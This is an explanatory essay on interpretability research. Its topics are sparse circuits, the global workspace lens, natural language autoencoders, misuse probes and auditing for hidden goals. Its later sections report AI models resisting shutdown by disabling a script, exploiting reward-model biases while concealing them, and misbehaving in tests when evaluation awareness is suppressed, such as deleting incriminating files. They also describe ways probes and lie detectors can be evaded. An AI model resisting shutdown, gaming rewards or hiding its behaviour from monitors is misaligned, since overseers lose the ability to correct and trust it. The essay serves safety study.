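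Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the list. This makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many channels. The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation over the training data.

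Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

The clearest example is a circuit that closes quoted text. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One neuron activates at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 *nodes* (neurons or single channels) and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could draw all of it.

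Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two, because one list can contain another. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. If the average is high, the model treats the list as nested and writes two brackets. But two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens and only 0.02 in 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for an ordinary one. The researchers tried long lists and the model failed as predicted. They could also make it write two brackets after an ordinary list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment.

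The researchers discovered the flaw by studying a sparse model, but the long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models. The flaw seems harder to guess than the repeated names in the 2022 study, and its presence in dense models is some of the best evidence that what researchers learn from a readable model can apply to an ordinary one.

Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that these circuits are much simpler than the one from 2022. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all, while the new method can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new method also passes a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model and his group created new ones.

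His group also examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even these were not fully separate from the rest of the network. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to other parts, and some components that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing which task it performed.

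The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say it will be infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way, or to fully interpret an existing one.

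They have begun to work around this with *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a calculation can start in one model and finish in the other with little change to the result. In one test, they found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

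The researchers suggest building bridges for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model, but they admit it might not achieve the ambitious goal. They also propose making interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones. Gao's nearer target is an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

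Gao wrote in December 2025 that randomly chosen neurons and connections in a sparse network were generally less readable than the circuits that researchers pick out. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test of single weights in two sparse models and two dense ones. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. Zeros do make a network easier to read, but when 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, the fraction of all weights with an explanation is very little evidence of how interpretable the nonzero ones are.

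### Four other approaches

*Circuit tracing*, the method behind the Dallas example, relies on a second network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLPs using readable features. When Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2025, the model with its MLPs replaced this way chose the same next token as the original about half the time, and the resulting diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes each head's attention pattern as given and doesn't explain it. Later work made progress on explaining these patterns, but Gao and colleagues say the explanations are usually not simple, because work is spread across heads much as features are spread across neurons.

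Parameter decomposition starts with the weights instead of the activations. Researchers try to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input. They check this by removing the components that should be irrelevant and seeing whether the output stays the same. The first versions recovered the right components in toy networks where researchers already knew them. Work on weights has continued, for instance in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). But in July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* said the field had yet to identify an interpretable way to divide up a dense model's weights.

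*Singular learning theory* is about which solutions a network learns. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, so the theory measures a solution's complexity by its *learning coefficient*, *λ*, rather than by the number of weights. With *n* training examples, a solution's score is approximately *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *L* is its average error and a lower score is better. A simple solution can score better while *n* is small, but a more accurate and complex one scores better as *n* grows, because *nL* grows faster than log *n*. This could explain why networks learn in stages, and researchers have used estimates of *λ* to find such stages in small language models. However, the theorems describe an idealised learner, and *λ* doesn't show what a solution does, only how complex it is.

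*Computational mechanics* is the study of what a good predictor has to keep track of. Suppose a hidden machine with three states produces a string of symbols. An observer who can't see the machine's state can assign a probability to each state and revise the probabilities after every symbol. Each possible set of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer visits can form a fractal. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such strings and found the same fractal in its residual stream. They had used the theory to predict what they would find before they opened the network, which is rare in this field. But they knew which machine had produced the strings, and nobody knows of an equivalent machine for English.

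### A shared workspace

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reported that, between reading a question and answering it, Claude models keep a small set of concepts ready for use in many different calculations. The term *global workspace* comes from a theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparison with people, who can describe a plan they are making but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

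Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculate

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ]

where *h*_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and *h*_final is the residual stream at the end of the network. The fraction describes how a tiny change in one would affect the other. The researchers average this over 1,000 prompts and over many positions in each, which removes effects that are peculiar to one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

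When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in its middle layers included "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

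Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer (8 for 6), by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the swapped direction for the intermediate concept had already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same point.

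The workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether it was special, Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find a direction for each intermediate concept, then split that direction into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part held about 10 to 15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers stopped that part from influencing the workspace later in the computation.

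Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the workspace more broadly hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but it reduced accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step almost to zero.

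Anthropic asked outside experts for their opinions. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda writes that he has reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models have some such working memory, but is less sure about its finer properties. He expects the lens to miss things and produce false positives, but to be moderately useful for suggesting why a model did something strange. He thinks SAEs capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones.

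The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. A more basic limitation, according to Nanda, is that it finds a model's *variables*, such as "spider", but reveals little about the *algorithm* that computes them. A complete account would need both. The work also leaves open whether harmful behaviour has to pass through the workspace, since a model might do something harmful as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage.

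The researchers did find concepts relevant to safety there. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes had words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its workspace during alignment tests, and suppressing them could make it behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but cautions that the intervention may partly work by stopping the model from writing certain words, since whether a model writes that it is in a test affects what it does next.

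### What stands in the way

In *cross-layer superposition*, a network spreads the computation of a feature over several layers, whereas researchers usually think of a feature as a direction at one point in the network. A method that studies one layer therefore captures only a fragment of the feature, or counts several fragments as separate features. Anthropic's circuit tracing deals with this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to all the later ones. This makes the circuit diagrams shorter, but the replacement network built from these features might skip steps that the original performs. Gao and colleagues similarly object that when a method explains a network through learned features, the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of description.

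Any method that replaces part of a model with something more readable introduces approximation error, which can build up across layers. If an explanation misses 5% of what happens at each of 20 layers, and the errors are independent, only about 36% remains after the last layer. This is only an illustration, since real errors can cancel out or grow, but it shows why a good approximation of each part may be a poor approximation of the whole. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but even OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features left a large error in GPT-4. Weight-sparse models avoid the problem because their circuits consist of the model's own weights, but explaining a dense model through bridges reintroduces it, since the bridges are approximate too.

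Self-repair makes it hard to tell what a component does by disabling it. Researchers can instead disable a whole circuit at once and see whether anything else takes over. In the weight-sparse models, nothing took over well enough to restore performance. That may be an advantage of sparse networks, which have less room for backup components, and Wang and colleagues' result shows that researchers can't assume the same of ordinary networks. Disabling larger groups of components catches more backups but creates far more combinations to test.

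Nearly all of these methods explain the choice of one token. An AI agent working on a long task may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the reason for a harmful action could lie in a file it read or a plan it wrote hours earlier. In the workspace experiments, suppressing the workspace hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text. To explain such a model, researchers have to follow its reasoning as it passes between the network and the text many times.

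Researchers can reduce the work by examining only the moment when an agent did something suspicious. Nanda hopes to use the Jacobian lens this way, and it takes little enough compute to apply to many positions. But somebody must first notice the action and find the moment that mattered, so this approach is much better suited to investigating known incidents than to showing that none will occur.

### Whether large models have short explanations

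Better methods might overcome these obstacles, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the project has a deeper problem. In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, they argue that a large model is a complex system with no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Its weights may fill terabytes, so any description a person could read and remember would leave out nearly everything. People who study other complex systems, such as the weather or the brain, mostly look for higher-level patterns instead of tracking every part. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend doing the same with AI, starting from patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts people care about.

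This is a strong objection to the hope that one person could understand a whole model. It is weaker against the idea that people could look up a short explanation of each part, or against ARC's plan to have an algorithm use explanations that nobody reads. Much of a model's size also comes from the number of facts it stores, and a person might learn how these are organised without memorising them all, as with an encyclopaedia.

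The workspace results support Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice, because researchers found a useful pattern without first explaining the circuits beneath it. They also suggest that large models contain more simple structure than the objection might lead people to expect. A small part of the activations had most of the influence on multi-step answers, and the same direction for "France" could help determine a capital, a language or a continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping a concept gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

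Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit how far ambitious interpretability can go. Their results can't rule this out, because they chose tasks that have simple solutions, such as closing a quotation. There may be no simple rule for a task like judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

Defenders of research on small models can point to scientists who began with simple cases. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance by crossing peas and counting their traits, though peas are only a small part of biology. Judah Folkman's drugs, which cut off the blood supply to tumours, cured cancer in mice long before doctors used the same approach in people, and he claimed only that the early results showed a benefit in mice. On this view, researchers should first learn what a real explanation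 looks like in a network small enough to check exhaustively, then find out which principles hold in larger ones.

The comparison is fair, but many drugs that cure mice fail in people, even though biologists have good reasons to think that mice and people share most of their basic biology. There is less evidence that different neural networks work alike, and it is mixed. The flaw with long lists appeared in both sparse and dense models. Induction heads, first described in much simpler settings, also appeared in the 2022 circuit, but they did a different job there. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even that modest increase in size seemed to make the behaviour more complicated.

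### Whether the field has good feedback

Gao says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has surprisingly good feedback, but also that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of. These claims can both be true, but a score of zero can't show whether this year's method is better than last year's, so all the useful feedback comes from weaker tests. Those tests help only if doing better on them also brings researchers closer to passing the stronger ones.

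The 2022 study shows that the simple test alone can make the worse of two explanations look better. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. The cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, while the better circuit was 0.46 away. The cruder circuit's weakness appeared only when the researchers disabled random sets of heads in both the circuit and the model. Both circuits failed the hardest test about equally badly, so it didn't show which was better.

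Researchers get better feedback on weight-sparse models because they can measure how small a circuit is and whether it is sufficient and necessary. By these standards, they have clearly improved on the work of 2022. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people can't always understand a small circuit, and they think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs.

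The most convincing feedback so far came from predicting what a model would do. The claim that the bracket circuit takes an average implied that long lists would cause it to make errors, a prediction that could easily have turned out false. Such predictions don't depend on a definition of full understanding, and critics who distrust every interpretability metric can still check them. ARC's challenge to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights has the same advantage.

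Gao is therefore right that researchers can tell a better explanation of a small circuit from a worse one. He has less evidence that they can tell how close they are to explaining a whole model. If the strongest tests give a method zero until it is nearly perfect, today's scores would be the same whether success were five years away or impossible.

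## The case for pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team argues for pragmatic interpretability because researchers can measure whether they have done something useful with a model, even if they can't measure how far they are from explaining all of it. The team thinks partial understanding is enough for useful safety work, and that researchers easily fool themselves unless they set tasks that can prove them wrong. It has also found that simple methods often do at least as well as sophisticated ones.

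The team adds that today's models have started to show the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that people had theorised about evaluation awareness for years, but hardly anyone had seen it before 2025. The exceptions were a few models that remarked that an odd sentence hidden in a long document looked like a test. Researchers have also become better at producing such behaviour on purpose. For instance, they can give a model a hidden goal by training it on invented documents, then test whether their methods find the goal. They call a model with a deliberately trained flaw a *model organism*.

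### One project from start to finish

A *reasoning model* is a language model with extra training in working through problems in writing before it answers. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what this extra training teaches. The team's simplified history of the project shows well how the team likes people to work.

The team began by choosing a *robustly useful setting*, one that resembles future systems in several important ways, so that their findings would be likely to matter. Reasoning models qualify, because progress with them could help explain why a model had, say, put a security flaw in important code. The team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 Small, since studying those could easily end up explaining quirks that no frontier model shares.

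They then tried a simple method, which was to take text written by the reasoning model and compare, at every token, the probabilities that it and the original *base model* gave to each possible next token. The two models mostly agreed, but they differed a lot at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model stops and reconsiders. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at reconsidering too. They guessed that the base model already had this skill but was bad at judging when to use it. The timing matters because a model gets stuck if it reconsiders too rarely and goes in circles if it does so too often.

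In this phase, researchers may follow their curiosity, but the team wants them to stop every few days and ask what the big idea is. When their time runs out (the team aims for two weeks), they should look for a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that can show whether they have found anything real. Talking to someone outside the project helps at this point.

Venhoff and Arcuschin's proxy task was to build a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when the base model should reconsider. The researchers triggered this with a steering vector. If their guess had been wrong, the hybrid should have done little better than the base model. It recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, but not all of it, so the training presumably teaches other things as well.

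The team calls the larger goal behind a proxy task a *North Star*. Reaching it would be a step towards making advanced AI go well. In this case, the North Star was to understand what reasoning training teaches. To check a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would convince anyone that the team had made progress towards the North Star.

More focused projects start with the North Star. A researcher who wants to know how aligned future models are might aim to stop models from behaving differently in tests, and choose suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model as a proxy task. The goal can also be provisional. The team searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some evaluation awareness and some apparent frustration (in one passage the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading"), but it says the work was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

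### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, is more complicated than the summary of 0% and then 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports experiments with 14 vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that a scenario was fictional and one stating that it was real. The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at every token, adjusting the strength by hand until the subtraction had a clear effect without garbling the output.

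The main test had 100 prompts that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often, but only some of them led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1 to 5% and at most 8 to 9%. The famous figure is therefore the largest of 14 results, each with a hand-picked strength. Even setting that selection aside, eight in 100 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%.

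| Test | Responses mentioning a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

To rule out the possibility that any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen SAE features and got no misaligned actions. This control suits the SAE vectors better than the prompt pairs, because the random features had the same strength as the SAE vectors, while the prompt pairs varied in strength.

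A harder problem is that a vector might represent more than the concept it's labelled with. Suppose a direction for "this is a test" is half awareness of tests and half a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting it would remove both, and the model would misbehave even if awareness of tests had never affected its behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour and the features didn't seem to be about ethics, but it couldn't definitively rule it out. The steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

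Longer simulations gave similar results. In one, the model ran a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo and learned that runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production as a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. Across these simulations, the increase in bad behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

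The DeepMind team concludes that the original tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic interprets the results more mildly. Without steering, its previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the temptation prompts and over 40% of the sabotage prompts, so even the steered Sonnet 4.5 did better. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 also reacted more strongly to the same steering, which suggests that some of the later improvement was genuine.

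The study supports simple methods, but its evidence is more mixed than Nanda's talk implies. The DeepMind team says the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that it can't think of a method it would expect to do better. But in the longer simulations, an SAE feature was one of the two vectors that stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers had chosen it because it became more active on such tests during training. They could have written a pair of prompts about fake content, but they would first have had to think of fake content as something to look for.

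The problem persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Why Gemini disabled a shutdown script

Nanda describes a scenario he considers plausible, in which a model puts a major security flaw into code used for monitoring. The cause might be sabotage or confusion, and he doubts that anyone will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

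Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attempts to give such an account of a less serious case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script meant to shut down its computer. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, designed the scenario.

Analysing Gemini's activations would have taken a lot of resources, so the team began by reading its chain of thought. This suggested that Gemini was resisting in a misguided effort to finish some maths problems, and clearer instructions ended the resistance. The team stopped there because it had a hypothesis and a successful prediction.

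A reader who commented under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought the result was better explained if the model realised that staying on is useful for many goals, but didn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. Another reader replied that a model might resist shutdown only because it would interrupt the task at hand, or because it had a more general tendency to protect itself whatever it was doing. This reader thought the narrower motive alone could explain the experiment, but didn't rule out the general one.

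Doubt about which instruction has priority may not fully explain shutdown resistance in other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It also reports that clearer and stronger instructions made a difference, but models were less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction was in the *system prompt*, where developers put standing instructions. Putting it there should have helped if the only problem were doubt about priority. Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's clearer prompt. Without access to those models, the DeepMind team could only speculate that models trained for coding might treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

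The simplest methods were enough to show that self-preservation isn't needed to explain Gemini's behavior, which is useful to know before anyone raises an alarm. But they didn't show what motives a model has in general. That would take experiments in which the urge to continue comes from training rather than from the prompt.

### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a contest in which teams looked for a model's hidden goal. The DeepMind team gives this contest as one example of a proxy task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in more detail and tests newer methods on it.

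The target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that the scoring models used in AI training all share 52 biases. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in the scoring, rather than only notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

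Experiments by Trenton Bricken and colleagues support the DeepMind team's complaint that some solutions amounted to a text search. They used AI agents as auditors. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional study. The autoencoder may have been working largely as a search engine for incriminating text, which might be very rare or absent in a real case.

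The game is also limited as a test for scheming because auditors know that the model has a hidden motive. Their success rate therefore doesn't measure how often they would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published a new tool for this kind of work in May 2026. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The activation verbalizer converts a set of activations into a few short paragraphs of English. The *activation reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original activations. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is accurate. If *h* is the original set of activations, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average over many texts, the score is

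1 − E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²] / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward an explanation for being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model might be thinking about as it read a text, so the verbalizer started out writing sensible English. As the reconstructions improved, its explanations became more informative on tests with known answers, such as whether an explanation revealed the user's occupation.

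The tool has already helped solve practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

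In another case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the sum before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with circuit tracing, which supported it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations contained signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding. The model never mentioned this awareness in the destructive-action tests. In real conversations, the explanations contained signs of it less than 1% of the time.

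Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these figures indirectly, by changing things that should affect its beliefs. Signs of awareness became more common when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and mostly less common when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. They warn against reading the percentages as probabilities, because they counted a conversation as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled explanations did. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of conversations would be flagged by accident. The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

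NLAs also did better than other tools in the auditing game. Agents that couldn't see the target's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most attempts fail even with an NLA, but an agent can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 75% of the time at a success rate of 13% per attempt, and about 26% of the time at a rate of 3%. In practice, attempts may all fail for the same reason, and someone still has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

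The test was also easier for the NLA than a real audit would be. The researchers trained it on activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for the hidden motive. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. And when agents could search the early training data that contained the fictional study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

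The most serious limitation is that the explanations can be wrong. They often include details that aren't in the text the model was reading, such as invented quotations. General themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable, so the researchers look for these and check important findings by other means. They could measure how often the explanations were wrong only for claims about the text, so claims about what the model was thinking might be wrong more or less often.

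NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each explanation is around 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens. This rules out using them to monitor a model throughout its training or an AI agent throughout a long task.

### Probes as cheap monitors

A probe has nearly the opposite strengths. It can only detect something its makers chose in advance, but running it takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already produced the activations the probe uses. This makes it practical to check every request for signs of misuse.

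Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied what it takes to make probes work in a commercial product. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. New designs fixed that problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across the full range of realistic conditions, including long conversations and deliberate attempts to evade them.

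They got the best accuracy at low compute by combining probes with a language model prompted to judge whether a request is harmful. A probe alone might flag too many innocent requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a probe catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent ones. A slower, more careful language model could then check only the flagged requests, using roughly 1% of the compute needed to check them all, but the five attempts the probe missed would still go undetected.

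The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now uses in Gemini. This is the clearest case of work on a model's internals protecting people today. Detecting misuse is easier than catching a scheming model, because developers can collect examples of people asking for help with a cyberattack, and these people can affect the model's activations only through what they write. Good examples of a model scheming are much harder to find, and a scheming model might learn to think in ways that the probe doesn't detect.

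### When success on the task stops meaning anything

A measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team accepts that this applies to proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector might get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

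The studies above contain real examples. If Anthropic had judged its vectors by how much they reduced the model's talk of being tested, all 14 would have looked successful, though several did not change the model's behavior. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs without the initial summaries, some produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. Even in the successful versions, writing quality steadily declined during training, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

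The team responds that researchers should keep trying to break their own results, test them under different conditions, and replace a proxy task when it no longer tracks the North Star. This worked in both of these cases because people could see that something was wrong, from the model's actions in one and the garbled text in the other. The advice is good, but it is least effective for deception, the problem that worries safety researchers most. It would be much harder to notice that a deception detector had stopped working, since a model that fooled it would look just like an honest one.

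Ngo also objected to the idea, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, of choosing a goal in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with those theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team replied that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great, and that people can treat the two-week limit as a reminder to decide whether to continue.

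### Whether today's models are the right ones to test on

Methods that work now may fail on more capable systems. The shutdown study relied on Gemini writing down its reasons, and OpenAI has since found Astra's chain of thought less revealing than its predecessor's. Steering against evaluation awareness could also become harder if future models recognise tests in more ways than a few vectors can suppress.

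Researchers who expect future models to hide their goals better than today's do can respond by training a model organism to hide a goal and testing which methods still find it. They then know the right answer, which they never do with a natural case. The comparison between 12 to 15% and less than 3% was possible only because everyone agreed on what the model's hidden motive was.

The DeepMind team favors model organisms that have one specific flaw to study. It is less keen on building a general replica of a misaligned future model, and it doesn't recommend model organisms for open-ended exploration, because researchers might spend months explaining a side effect of the artificial training. A flaw trained in with a few thousand invented documents may be stored quite differently from one that developed over a long period of ordinary training, and could be easier or harder to find.

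Researchers can also make a task harder without changing the model. To imitate studying an AI too advanced for people to understand, they can avoid reading the model's outputs themselves and show them only to a weaker model. The team thinks some problems should wait. For example, it considers detecting deception extremely important in models that reason in activations instead of words, but it doesn't know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively. Waiting is risky if those models arrive soon, and the alarm over Astra's design suggests they might.

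Neither kind of test can replace the other, because a natural case shows that a problem exists and what it looks like, while a model organism shows how often a method gets the right answer. Anthropic used both for NLAs, whose explanations would be less believable without the game.

### Two scoreboards

NLAs are also the main example in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which argues that research judged by both understanding and performance ends up pursuing only performance. According to the post, NLAs may eventually fail by both standards. They don't provide the understanding that comes from looking inside a network, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation. And since they can describe thoughts the model never had, they may not be safe to rely on as monitors.

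Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit both problems, but the verdict seems too harsh. The explanations led them to faulty training data that they might not otherwise have looked for, and from it they learned why the model was switching languages. This is useful understanding, even though they still can't explain how the verbalizer produced the explanations. As for safety, nobody proposes to trust a single explanation. An investigator can use a tool that is often wrong in its details, as long as they can check its suggestions another way.

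The broader concern in the post, about which projects survive, is reasonable. The DeepMind team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the investment, even though it considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. There is rarely a baseline to compare such discoveries against.

But one project the team supervised met both standards. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they came across SAE features that were active for people and places the model could recall facts about. They predicted that steering with these features would change whether the model answered that it didn't know. It did. They could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. A researcher could cheat on this task by searching for any vector that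 affects such answers. The result means more because Obeso and Ferrando had found the features without reference to whether the model would refuse to answer.

### Whether interpretability has to succeed completely

Nanda says that interpretability researchers used to focus on a few narrow ways of being useful, such as reverse-engineering a model so thoroughly that they could rule out deception. On this view of the field's purpose, mechanistic interpretability has to achieve something very ambitious to be useful at all.

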